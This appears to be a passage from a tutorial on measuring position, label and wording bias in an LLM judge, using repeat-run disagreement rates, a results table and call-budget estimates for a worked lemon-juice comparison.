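The effect of a feature can be estimated by comparing prompts that differ only in that feature, then subtracting the rate at which repeated runs of the same prompt disagree. The two runs disagreed for two of the eight prompts, or 25%. To measure the effect of order, both runs of each prompt are compared with both runs of the prompt that has the same label and wording but the other order. Eight of these 16 comparisons disagree, or 50%. Subtracting the 25% leaves 25 percentage points due to order.

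| Feature | Lemon juice's share of wins | Disagreement | After subtracting repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 100% first, 50% second | 50% | 25% |
| Label | 88% as Article 14, 63% as Article 52 | 38% | 13% |
| Wording | 75% with each | 25% | 0% |

Lemon juice won 12 of the 16 calls, all eight when it was listed first and four of the eight when it was listed second. A judge that only followed position would have chosen it eight times, so this judge seems to lean towards lemon juice, but order also has a strong influence. The tester should decide what counts as a win before seeing the results. A strict rule might require a majority in each order, under each label and with each wording. Lemon juice would fail that rule because it won only half the calls when listed second. With so few calls the percentages are rough, and if the provider reveals probabilities, comparing logits gives more precise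 estimates.

Four of the eight prompts are enough to balance all three features, which reduces the number of calls to eight, including repeats. For example, two prompts with "better" could list lemon juice first as Article 14 and second as Article 52, and two with "stronger" could list it first as Article 52 and second as Article 14. The drawback is that an effect of order would look the same as an interaction between label and wording.

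Running the full protocol on 1,000 pairs would take 16,000 calls. Running it first on a random 100 pairs would take 1,600, and the results can be used to decide how to test the other 900. If only order affects the judgements in the sample, running each remaining pair once in each order adds 1,800 calls, for a total of 3,400.
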